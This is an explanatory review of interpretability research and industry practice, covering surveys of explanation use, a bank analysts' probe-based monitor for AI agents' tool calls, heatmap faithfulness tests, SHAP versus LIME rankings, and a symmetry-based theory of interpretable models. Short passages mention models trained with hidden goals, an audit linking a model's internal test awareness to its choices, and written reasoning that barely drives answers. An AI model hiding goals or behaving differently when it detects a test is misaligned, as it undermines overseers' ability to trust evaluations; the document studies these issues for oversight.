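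The two sides agree on quite a lot. Bau and Nanda both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which concedes that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. The team thinks too many researchers already do, but admits that this is hard to tell.

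A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), raises a harder objection to the pragmatic approach. It argues that if interpretability has to beat black-box methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. Nanda's team partly answers this by choosing tasks that require understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

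Bau's argument is a good defence of research that is done to gain knowledge and has no practical use yet. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism for much the same reason. But the argument does not cover most of the papers they surveyed, in which researchers propose new methods and claim practical benefits. Because of those claims, it is fair to ask whether the methods have helped anyone outside the laboratory.

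## How companies use interpretability and why their efforts do not add up

Studies since about 2020 have found that banks, insurers and software firms use some interpretability methods, mainly feature attribution, and mainly so that engineers can check their own models. But each company has had to work out for itself which method to use, whom to use it for, and how to tell whether the explanations are good.

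### Practice around 2020

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods and talked about what they would want from them. The rest described what their organisations had done.

The paper lists eight deployed uses of interpretability, five for machine-learning engineers and three for domain experts (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). None served the people affected by the models' decisions. Six used feature attribution, including the one for loan officers, where the model predicted loan repayment.

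The organisations kept explanations in-house for several reasons. Explanations often conflicted with what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern, so some organisations had an expert check them before users saw them. These conflicts were useful for debugging because they showed engineers where to look. Some explanations took too long to compute for a live service, and others risked revealing private information. It was also hard to find realistic examples of changes that would have reversed a decision.

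Organisations were weak at judging their explanations. The criterion for the loan officers' explanations was completeness, which for feature attribution means that the shares of credit add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. SHAP, the most common attribution method in the study, meets this criterion by construction, so meeting it is no evidence that the explanations help loan officers make better decisions. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that organisations "lack frameworks for deciding why they want an explanation". They add that executives sometimes treated explainability as a formality for meeting their company's AI principles.

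Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Five worked in banking or finance, three of them on credit models. The study distinguishes people who build a model, people who look for cases it gets wrong, and people who use its output. At a bank, these might be a data scientist, a risk specialist and a loan officer. The study found that people in these roles negotiate what a model means from planning through deployment, and that this process builds trust between colleagues as well as in the model. Most research methods address the much smaller problem of explaining a finished model to one person.

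Neither sample was random. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, and Hong and colleagues started recruiting with people they knew. Both studies also predate the spread of large language models, so they are better read as history than as a description of companies in 2026.

### What has changed since

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 studies of responsible-AI practice. It finds that practitioners have become more aware of the subject, the work has become more routine, and more companies use toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But practitioners often still lack training, expertise and organisational support, and the tools are poorly adapted to particular products, industries and stages of development.

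The review covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as interpretability, so it is unclear how much of the progress applies to interpretability. It also relies heavily on practitioners' accounts of their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, while only nine included anyone from Asia.

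For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of explaining language-processing models, nine or ten of them from industry (the paper gives both numbers). All 15 used methods such as SHAP or LIME, but 11 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Seven considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable, and the others did not.

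Several complaints were about computing resources. Generating explanations used a lot of memory and could take too long for a live product, and the usual methods were not feasible for large language models. The interviews ended in September 2024. Companies have since adopted larger models and agents, so this problem has probably worsened.

The most recent figures come from a survey in which Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used post-hoc methods about a recent project. They ran the survey alongside their analysis of 617 papers.

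| Answer | Share | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% | 24 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% | 10 |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into existing workflows | 38.2% | 13 |
| Did not know which method to choose | 23.5% | 8 |
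| Found explanations at least moderately helpful | 76.5% | 26 |

The 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Some of this variety is reasonable because their tasks differed, but the reasons they gave suggest that they often chose a technique because it was convenient. Of the 34 people, 26 found explanations helpful and 15 did not know how to check them, so at least seven must have been in both groups. Reports that explanations are helpful should be treated with caution, because the data scientists in Kaur's study were confident about charts they had misread.

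The survey provides little evidence about companies. Twenty-four of the respondents worked at universities and only six in industry, so at least nine of the 15 who could not check an explanation worked outside industry. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of people who could not check an explanation could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. People who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer.

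Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine other respondents from these figures because those respondents had used only models that are interpretable by design. Seven of the nine said this had helped significantly, and two said moderately. This may be partly because they did not have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model, though three of the nine still did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

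Fifteen of the 34 compared explanations with expert knowledge, which was the most common check. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, points out a danger in this. It cites research by Han and colleagues in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched what they already knew, whether or not the explanations reflected the model. For example, a loan officer who expects income to matter may accept a false explanation that puts income first.

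### A monitor for AI agents at a bank

Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, applied mechanistic interpretability to finance in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders and related tools on the openly available language models GPT-2 and Gemma, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial text and detecting bias. They believed their work was the first of its kind in finance, but *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services* (2024) had appeared ten months earlier. This suggests that efforts in the same industry can begin without building on each other.

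In a second paper with the same main title, Tatsat and Shater (2026) propose a monitor for agents. At each step, an agent either answers directly or calls a tool, for example to download market data, run a risk calculation or place a trade. The bank's logs show a wrong choice only after the agent has made it. The monitor reads the model's internal activity just before each step and estimates whether the task requires a tool and how risky the next tool call would be.

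The monitor averages the model's activity over the last 32 tokens, or fragments of text, at several layers of the network. Sparse autoencoders split this activity into components, and a probe combines their strengths into a probability:

$$p(\text{tool needed}) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here $z$ lists the strengths of the components, $w$ gives each one a weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. A second probe sorts tool calls into low, medium and high risk. Looking something up is usually low risk, while sending a message outside the company or logging in to an account is high risk.

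If the first probe indicates that a tool is needed but the agent is about to answer without one, the bank could pause the agent for review. It could also require approval for any call that the second probe rates as high risk.

Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on public records of agents' work, using the open-weight models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probe for tool need gave the stronger and more stable signal. The risk probe's signal depended more on the setting and on how they defined the risk classes.

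Tatsat and Shater recommend a probe that uses sparse autoencoders, although a simpler probe that read the raw activity predicted better. They prefer the sparse autoencoders because an auditor can see which named components triggered a warning. That advantage depends on the names being right, and a language model writes them, as one did for the components that performed poorly in the steering benchmark. Tatsat and Shater also switched off the most important components, which tested what the probe relied on but, as they acknowledge, did not show that the agent's own decision depended on the same components.

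The paper describes how a bank might deploy the monitor but tests it only on public data. Its authors were still promoting the method in October 2026, in Cesa and Cardona Castellanos's *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026), a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net.

Another bank could copy the procedure but not the finished monitor. Each of the two models needed its own sparse autoencoders and probes, and a bank with different tools would probably need its own risk labels. Neither the procedure nor the monitor would help with the loan model, which takes 23 numbers as input and doesn't call tools.

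### Heatmaps for faulty wafers

Manufacturers use image classifiers to inspect products, often with a heatmap meant to show which parts of the image mattered. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested whether such heatmaps are faithful, using 172,950 labelled maps of silicon wafers from a public data set. Each map shows which chips on a wafer are defective, and the classifier must recognise the pattern they form, such as a ring or a scratch.

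Their main test deletes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and tracks the model's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. The researchers tested four kinds of network, each with a heatmap method suited to its design, and replaced deleted pixels with zeros. A small vision transformer scored 0.211, and the other three networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The transformer's heatmaps therefore looked far more faithful, although the transformer classified wafers less accurately.

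When they blurred the pixels instead of replacing them with zeros, the ranking reversed. Both ways of deleting a pixel seem reasonable, so a factory that tried only one could easily have chosen the wrong heatmaps. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model, the heatmap method and the test together.

The comparison also included RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the model's confidence changes, without looking inside the network. In the version of the test that used zeros, RISE scored about 0.1 for all four networks, better than any method matched to a network's design. So a method that uses a network's internals is not always more faithful than one that only runs the network.

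This university study used small networks and low-resolution images, and it did not test whether inspectors caught more faults. A trial on a second public data set, with photographs of manufactured objects, suggested that the results also depend on the task. A factory should therefore not adopt the rankings, but it could repeat the audit on its own images and record how it deleted the pixels.

### Inspection before release

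AI developers have full access to their own models, and Anthropic uses that access to assess models for release. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema describes, a judge counted the transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were linked to the model's choices.

The count helps Anthropic decide how far to trust its own tests, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. The count also would not help with the loan model, which cannot recognise a test.

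Even developers have no single method they can rely on. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, which catalogues current techniques, says that different teams mapped the concepts in the same model and got different results. A component researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. The post says that researchers then gave up hope of finding one true technique. This is a commentator's summary, not a study, but its account is consistent with the poor benchmark results for sparse autoencoders.

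The three efforts are hard to combine because they measure different things. Barclays's analysts measured how well a probe predicts the right next action, the wafer researchers measured how quickly a classifier loses confidence, and Anthropic's judge counted transcripts. Even together, these results would not show a bank how to explain why it refused a loan.

### Two rankings for one refusal

The problem remains even within feature attribution, the most widely used family of methods. Suppose the bank's risk score depends on only two inputs, the number of missed payments $m$ and the percentage of available credit in use $u$:

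$$\text{risk} = 0.20 + 0.15 \times \min(m, 2) + 0.005 \times (u - 40)$$

The term $\min(m, 2)$ means that missed payments after the second do not change the score. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. An applicant with four missed payments and 60% of their credit in use scores 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.60, so the bank refuses the loan.

SHAP explains a score by comparing it with a reference. If the reference is a typical applicant with no missed payments and 40% of their credit in use, SHAP assigns 0.30 to missed payments and 0.10 to credit use. LIME fits a simple model to the scores of slightly altered copies of the applicant, for instance with three to five missed payments and 50–70% of their credit in use. The number of missed payments doesn't affect the scores of these copies, so LIME gives it no weight.

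| Method | Missed payments | Credit use | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, against an applicant with no missed payments and 40% credit use | 0.30 | 0.10 | Missed payments |
| SHAP, against an applicant with two missed payments and 40% credit use | 0 | 0.10 | Credit use |
| LIME, using similar applicants | 0 per payment | 0.005 per percentage point | Credit use |

The two SHAP results differ on which input mattered most, yet both are complete in the sense Bhatt's organisations used. The first pair of numbers adds up to 0.40, the difference between 0.60 and the typical applicant's 0.20. The second adds up to 0.10, the difference between 0.60 and 0.50.

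All three results are correct because they measure different things. The first explains why this applicant seems riskier than a typical one. LIME's result describes the effect of small changes, which is closer to what the applicant needs to know. Cutting credit use to 40% would lower the score to 0.50 and get the loan approved. But an auditor who saw only LIME's result might wrongly conclude that the model ignores missed payments. Without any missed payments, the applicant would have scored 0.30 and got the loan.

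Anyone can resolve this disagreement by reading the formula. With a network of 12,601 parameters, the bank's engineers would see only the conflicting rankings and might not know whether the methods measured different things or one had failed.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite 2022 work by Krishna and others on such contradictions, which leave researchers unsure which method to adopt. Testing the methods for faithfulness may not settle the choice, because each test measures a different aspect of faithfulness and a method can pass one test and fail another. Some tests scramble the network and check whether the explanation changes. Others remove the inputs that the explanation ranks as important, or retrain the model without them.

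### What toolkits leave open

Several companies have collected interpretability methods in free software toolkits, including IBM's AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), Microsoft's InterpretML and Meta's Captum, which is for networks built with PyTorch. A toolkit saves engineers from programming each method from a paper, which matters because ease of use strongly influences which methods they choose. But a toolkit that runs both SHAP and LIME on the refused applicant will return both rankings, and the engineer still has to choose between them.

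Toolkits do give some guidance. AIX360, published by Arya and colleagues, includes a taxonomy that helps users find a suitable kind of method, for example based on whether they want to explain a single decision or the whole model. This rules out many unsuitable methods. But SHAP and LIME both explain single decisions of a finished model, so the taxonomy doesn't settle the choice between them. The bank also can't use it to decide which reference applicant to use. AIX360 also has automatic measures of explanation quality, but the wafer study shows how much a result can depend on the details of such a measure.

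People interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues complained that some software libraries were no longer maintained and that existing tools covered only a fixed set of classification tasks. A bank could use such a tool to explain why a model labelled an email as a complaint, but not why the model drafted a particular reply. Some interviewees wanted an open platform for sharing methods, data and tests, as developers do with models on Hugging Face. This would make methods easier to find and maintain, but someone would still have to establish when each one is valid.

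### Access and expertise

Most methods that examine a model's internals require access to its weights, or at least its internal activity. A bank has both for a loan model it trains itself, but when it uses a language model through a supplier's online service, it usually sees only the text that goes in and comes out. It therefore couldn't run the Barclays monitor on that model.

This seems to be a common obstacle in finance. In an online discussion of the 2025 Barclays paper, a user called ashater, writing as one of its authors, said that the industry mostly used closed models from vendors, which were very hard to validate or interpret. The user added that validation was still mostly behavioural and that the team was pushing for models with open weights. This is the impression of one person with a method to promote, but it would explain why both Barclays papers used open models. A bank that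 switches to open models gives up any closed model that does the job better. The vendor could instead run the internal checks and report the results, but the bank could not verify them.

A bank with full access still needs people who can interpret what they find. One example in the study by Dhaini and colleagues was an engineer without medical knowledge, who might not understand explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts and might end up ignoring them. Similarly, the bank's engineers may not know which reasons for refusing a loan are sound, and its loan officers may not know that a SHAP value depends on a reference applicant.

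Ramachandram and colleagues describe how a bank would make explanations part of a loan officer's work. The bank would add a step in which officers compare the explanation with their usual criteria before deciding whether to follow the recommendation. It would also train officers to do this and record how the explanation affected the decision. This work takes staff time, and the bank would have to redo part of it whenever a new model came with a different kind of explanation.

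## Proposals for a general theory of interpretability

The refused applicant got conflicting rankings from SHAP and LIME because the two methods answer different questions, and nobody had first decided which question an explanation of a refusal should answer. Some researchers think the whole field has this problem and want a formal definition of interpretability from which engineers could derive methods. This section examines a proposal by Pietro Barbiero of IBM Research and co-authors at several European universities. They complain that existing definitions are not "actionable", meaning that nobody can work out from them how to build a model. Orgad and colleagues use the same word for findings that lead to a decision.

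### From one definition to three premises

The group published a first version in August 2025. It defined a model as interpretable if a person could predict its outputs by simulating it, and described how to build one. The model should compress its inputs into a few concepts, match those concepts to the person's own, and combine them in small steps that each use few inputs.

In January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, expanded this into four conditions. A symmetry is a change that leaves something important the same, as rotating a circle leaves its shape the same. For the loan model, the four symmetries would require roughly the following:

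- Inference equivariance: a loan officer can predict the model's decision by reasoning in the officer's own terms.
- Information invariance: the model condenses an application into a smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the decision.
- Concept-closure invariance: what the model treats as "heavy borrowing" covers the same applicants as what the officer calls heavy borrowing.
- Structural invariance: the model combines these concepts with a kind of rule that the officer can follow.

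They hypothesized that these four are enough. They no longer treated using few inputs as a basic principle, because how simple a model needs to be depends on who is using it.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026) reduced the list to three premises: the model and its user share concepts, the outputs depend only on those concepts, and the rule that combines them is simple enough for the user. Predicting the model's output is no longer a separate symmetry, because it should follow from the others. Concepts also became a matter of degree. The test is now whether the model and the officer rank applicants in the same order, rather than whether an applicant counts as a heavy borrower, as in the January version.

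The most important change is that the June version no longer requires an interpretable model's summary to keep everything relevant to the output, as the January version did. It treats lost information as a separate problem, which an extra component can repair. It also replaces most of the category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with calculus, so that engineers can measure how far a model violates each premise.

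### Predicting a model in one's own terms

Inference equivariance compares two routes to the same answer. On one route, the officer translates an application into familiar terms and predicts the decision with a mental model. On the other, the bank runs the actual model and translates its output. The model passes if both routes always lead to the same result. For a model with definite outputs, this is

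$$\tau(f(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $f$ is the model, $h$ is the officer's mental model and $\tau$ is the translation. The January paper states the condition for probabilities, but the idea is the same.

Suppose the loan model receives two coded inputs. The translation turns $x_1 = 1$ into "missed two payments last year", $x_2 = 1$ into "uses more than 80% of available credit", and an output of 1 into "refuse". The model refuses only if both inputs are 1, as Officer A expects. Officer B expects the bank to refuse everyone who missed two payments.

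| $x_1, x_2$ | Translated input | Model's decision | Officer A predicts | Officer B predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | No missed payments, low credit use | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 0, 1 | No missed payments, high credit use | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 1, 0 | Missed payments, low credit use | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 1, 1 | Missed payments, high credit use | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

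Officer A's rule matches the model in every row. Officer B's rule fails in the third row, and one failure is enough to break the condition. However, the definition only requires that some rule the person could grasp matches the model. Officer B could presumably follow an "and" rule once a colleague explained it, so the model counts as interpretable for Officer B even though Officer B currently misunderstands it. The definition covers what a person could understand, which may differ a lot from what they understand now.

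An officer could also memorise the table and predict outputs without understanding them. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give this as a reason for adding the structural condition. They illustrate the condition with a student who can only add up weighted factors and a researcher who can follow a slightly richer rule.

Their example also works as a fraud check. Suppose a bank flags an applicant when stated income and actual deposits disagree, so that one is high and the other is low. The student tries to reproduce this check by assigning points to income and deposits. High income alone must add enough points to trigger a flag, and so must high deposits alone. An applicant with both would then get even more points, but the bank does not flag that applicant, so no such system works. The researcher can also deduct points when both are high, which reproduces the check exactly, so the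 same model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

### How concepts shrink the table

Checking every row is feasible with two yes-or-no inputs, but each additional input doubles the number of rows. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far too many for any computer to check.

Suppose the model's output depends on the image only through four yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the drawn shape contains a closed loop. The table then has 2⁴ = 16 rows, and checking the output for one combination of concepts checks it for every image with that combination.

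The table grows again as concepts are added, and 12 concepts need 4,096 rows. The August 2025 version therefore recommended building the rule from small pieces. If the 12 concepts form four groups of three, and each group produces one yes-or-no verdict, people can check four tables of eight rows and one table of 16 rows that combines the verdicts, for a total of 48 rows.

The saving applies only to the part of the model that goes from concepts to output. The part that computes the concepts from the raw image still has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so people can only test it on samples, as Shen would test the whole model. How much this matters depends on the data. Anyone can read and check a comparison such as whether an applicant uses more than 80% of their credit. But recognising a closed loop in a photograph may take a neural network, which can be as opaque as the one the concepts were meant to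 explain.

### Turning the premises into constraints

Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a quantity that should equal zero.

For shared concepts, the quantity is a penalty for ranking examples in the wrong order. If officers consider one applicant more financially stretched than another, the model must also give that applicant a higher "stretched" score, but its scores don't have to match the officers'. For example, if officers score two applicants at 0.50 and 0.51, a model that scores them at 0.20 and 0.90 satisfies the constraint despite being far off. A model that scores them at 0.51 and 0.50 violates it, even though both scores are very close. In a small test with artificial data, an ordinary network trained to match the scores had the smallest average error but reversed the most pairs.

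For outputs that depend only on concepts, the constraint compares directions of change:

$$1 - \frac{\|Q_c^\top Q_f\|_F^2}{\operatorname{rank}(\nabla_z f)} = 0$$

The columns of $Q_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the input changes that the concepts respond to. The columns of $Q_f$ do the same for the output. $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, and $\operatorname{rank}(\nabla_z f)$ is the number of independent directions that affect the output. With one concept and one output, the fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

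Suppose the loan model's only concept is debt, $d$, but its score is $3d + 4p$, where $p$ is the default rate in the applicant's postcode and both inputs are on the same scale. The concept increases fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the score in the direction (3/5, 4/5). The squared cosine of the angle between these directions is (3/5)² = 0.36, so the violation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the bank removes the postcode term, the violation falls to zero.

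The constraint for simple rules depends on what the user can follow. If the officer can follow only linear effects, the contribution of any value must equal the average of the contributions of two values equally far above and below it. The formula behind the earlier refusal fails this test because it caps the effect of missed payments. One missed payment adds 0.15 to the risk score and three add 0.30, which averages 0.225, but two also add 0.30. Credit use passes the test because its effect has no cap. The bank could remove the cap on missed payments, which might make the formula less accurate, or decide that its officers can understand a cap and allow a wider family of rules.

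Developers can enforce these constraints in two ways. They can add the penalties to the error that training tries to minimise:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 C_1 + \lambda_2 C_2 + \lambda_3 C_3$$

Each $C$ measures the violation of one premise, and each $\lambda$ sets how much that violation matters. This works with any kind of network, but it only encourages good behaviour on the training data. Alternatively, developers can build the constraints into the architecture:

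$$f(z) = F\big(c_1(z), \dots, c_l(z); \theta\big)$$

Here $z$ is the model's representation of the input, $c_1$ to $c_l$ are the concept scores, $\theta$ denotes the adjustable parameters, and $F$ can take only forms the user can follow. The postcode can then influence the decision only by changing a concept score.

In another small test, a penalty made the output follow the concept only near one chosen point, while the architecture made it do so everywhere. The comparison unfairly favours the architecture, because the researchers applied the penalty only at that point. But the general argument is sound, since a penalty cannot correct behaviour on inputs that training does not cover.

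The architecture gives weaker guarantees about shared concepts. The proof that it ranks examples correctly covers only pairs from the training data and requires a technical condition, so the model could still misrank new applicants. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method, including their own language model, builds shared concepts into its architecture from the start, and that doing so at scale is an open problem.

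The tools that companies use most do not meet the theory's criteria. In a comparison of dozens of methods, LIME, SHAP and sparse autoencoders satisfy none of the three premises, because they describe a model that remains free to use any information in any way. Linear models and decision trees also fail, on the grounds that their inputs are merely assumed to be human concepts. This objection is fair when the inputs are pixels, but much weaker for the bank, where most of the 23 inputs have names that a loan officer would recognise. A short decision tree could plausibly satisfy all three premises there.

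### Experiments with language models

To test the theory on language, Barbiero and colleagues trained five small models from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. All five had a four-layer design based on GPT-2 and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Four of them also predicted 623 concepts, which software had extracted from the text, and used a weighted sum of those concepts to help choose the next token.

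The four models differed mainly in what they could use besides concepts. One used concepts alone. The other three added a residual, a component that supplies information the concepts miss. The first residual had no restrictions. The second followed the design of Steerling, a commercial concept-based language model, and was trained not to repeat what the concepts contain. The third, the researchers' own design, was isolated so that it could not affect how the concept part learns.

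They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also altered concepts inside each model and measured how much its predictions changed.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no concepts | 4.21 million | Lowest | Not applicable |
| Concepts only | 4.92 million | More than ten times the ordinary model's | Strongest |
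| Unrestricted residual | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of concepts only |
| Steerling-like residual | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Weakest |
| Isolated residual | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four concept models | About two-thirds of concepts only |

All four concept models recognised the concepts well, and adding a residual did not make them worse at it. The isolated design also responded to steering. Switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the matching tokens compared with switching the group off, a result similar to that of the model with concepts alone.

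So the isolated residual seems to be an improvement on an unrestricted one, which absorbs most of the concepts' influence. According to the abstract, such models "match" equivalent opaque ones, but according to the results section, they close most of the gap. The model with the isolated residual also had 43% more parameters than the ordinary one. All five models are tiny compared with commercial language models, so the results may not hold at a useful scale.

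The same paper examines a larger model, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and 33,000 concepts learned from labels. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of these concepts (1.5%). The analysis left out another 101,000 concepts that the model had learned without labels, so it does not show how much the complete model relies on the labelled ones. The researchers acknowledge that even 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect, but when they forced the model to use only 16, its predictions became worse.

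They also tested the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. For Qwen2.5, the violation of the second premise was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the answer depended little on the written reasoning. This is a reason to check such text before treating it as an explanation, though it can still be useful. For example, Nanda's team read Gemini's written reasoning and found the confusion behind its behaviour.

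### Is the accuracy trade-off an artefact?

The boldest claim in the June paper is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Its own mathematics shows why a trade-off arises:

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $Y$ is the true outcome, $Z$ is the model's full representation of the input, $C$ is the set of concepts, and $\hat{Y}$ is the interpretable model's prediction. Information can be lost at either step, because the concepts may leave out something that matters or the permitted rules may be too simple to use everything the concepts contain.

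The fraud check shows how restricting a model to simple rules can reduce its accuracy. If all four combinations of income and deposits are equally common, and the fraud cases are exactly those where the two disagree, the student's best points system is right 75% of the time, while the researcher's rule is always right. The bank therefore loses accuracy by requiring interpretability if its users are like the student, but not if they are like the researcher. If a loan model's concepts are the 23 inputs themselves, nothing is lost at the first step, and only the restriction to simple rules can reduce accuracy, by an amount the bank can measure on its own data.

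For language, the loss was very large, as the tenfold rise in perplexity shows. The researchers' remedy is to add the residual, $r$:

$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)$$

They first train the concept part $F$ without the residual, then train the residual to correct the remaining errors. Switching the residual off later leaves exactly the concept part. They also encourage consistency, meaning that a change to a concept should change the complete model's score and the concept part's score by the same amount.

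Suppose the concept part gives an applicant a risk score of 0.45, which is below the bank's limit of 0.50. The residual adds 0.15, so the total is 0.60 and the bank refuses the loan. The officer can explain the 0.45 in full, but nobody can explain the residual that pushed the score over the limit.

Consistency guarantees that if lowering the debt concept takes 0.10 off the concept part, it also takes 0.10 off the total. The total would then fall to 0.50, and the bank would approve the loan. But this guarantee holds only when someone edits the concept inside the model and the application stays the same. If the applicant really pays off debt, the application changes too, and the residual may change with it. If the residual rose from 0.15 to 0.20, the total would be 0.55, and the bank would refuse again.

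The complete model therefore breaks the theory's own second premise, because its output can change while every concept stays the same. The comparison of methods lists the isolated design as satisfying that premise, but only its concept part does. When the researchers switched the residual off, perplexity returned to about the level of the model with concepts alone, so the interpretable part performs much worse than the complete model.

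The experiments show a severe trade-off for next-token prediction with 623 concepts and a good way of working around it, but they do not show that the trade-off is an artefact. A larger or better set of concepts might shrink it, and it does not arise where the concepts and permitted rules already capture everything useful. The residual is also informative. A bank could record how often the residual reverses the concept part's decision and send the applications where this happens to a person.

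### Who supplies the concepts?

The theory needs examples that people have already scored. In the language experiments, software extracted the concepts, so the tests measured whether a model recognised them, not whether people would agree with the labels.

To demonstrate the risk, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red, and tested whether three models that process images and text could rank them. The models often disagreed with each other and with the correct order. Two of them sometimes changed their answer depending on which image came first. The researchers fixed the worst model, without retraining it, by matching each image to the nearest in a sequence of examples they had already ordered.

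That works for redness because a computer can set the exact intensity. Nothing comparable exists for "financially stretched", and two experienced officers might rank the same applicants differently. The researchers reply that the theory is meant to vary with the user, since each premise refers to a particular person or group. They give the same answer to the view that no universal definition of interpretability is possible. But a model built around the officer's concepts may not be interpretable to the applicant or the auditor, so the bank would have to decide whose concepts to use.

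Another possible objection is that the conditions leave out something important, such as a kind of simplicity that nobody has formalised. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues answer that researchers can add symmetries as they discover new requirements. This is reasonable, but a model that passes today's conditions might then fail later ones. The June paper still lists the completeness of the premises as an open question.

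### Do people behave like the ideal user?

The theory represents a user by the concepts they have and the rules they can follow, and it assumes that someone already knows both. Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical fact that needs no user study. Studies are needed only to choose the premises, decide how to present the model, and test claims that people can predict it or intervene in it correctly. None of the experiments they report tested whether people could do either.

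The apartment-price experiments offer a rough test of the theory. Their two-feature formula was linear and used familiar concepts, so it should satisfy all three premises for most adults. As the theory implies, it helped people predict the model's output, but seeing a formula did not help them correct the model's mistake. This result does not contradict the premises, which concern only whether people can follow a model. A bank usually also needs them to notice when the model is wrong.

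The number of concepts a model uses also matters more to people than it does in the basic theory. A formula with two features and one with eight are equally linear, as is a language model that adds up 623 weighted concepts for each token. Developers can limit the number of concepts. The researchers treat such limits as optional because they do not suit every field, but most users probably need some limit.

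### Can engineers use the mathematics?

The January paper addresses the objection that its mathematics is unfamiliar even to many interpretability researchers. It argues that this is a drawback of being precise, and that readers can understand each symmetry through an example without learning the formalism. The June version goes further to meet the objection by using mathematics that many engineers learn at university and providing a software library and code for the experiments. Whether software could derive the constraints automatically is still an open question.

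An engineer at the bank could probably apply the theory to the loan model without reading the proofs. The engineer would list the concepts, ask officers to rank some applicants on any concept that is not already an input, choose a family of rules, and train a model of that form. Most of this is ordinary work. The theory would not help with a language model that the bank can use only through a supplier's online service. Even for the loan model, the bank would have to find out from its officers which concepts they share and how complicated a rule they can follow, because the mathematics does not determine either.

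## Proposals for common tests of interpretability methods

A bank could train a loan model that meets every condition in Barbiero's theory and still not know whether the model's explanations help anyone. Other researchers think the main thing missing is a shared standard of success, and three groups each proposed one in 2026. Orgad and colleagues would judge a method by the decisions it changes. Sanchez and Yu would use five tiers of evidence, and Moshkovitz and colleagues would ask whether researchers have stated the method's purpose precisely enough to test.

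### Findings that change a decision

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. If the bank's engineers discover that the loan model relies on place of birth and retrain it without that input, the discovery is actionable. It is not actionable if they only paste a chart into a report and release the model as planned. In older research on loan refusals, "actionable" describes more narrowly advice that an applicant can follow, such as raising their income.

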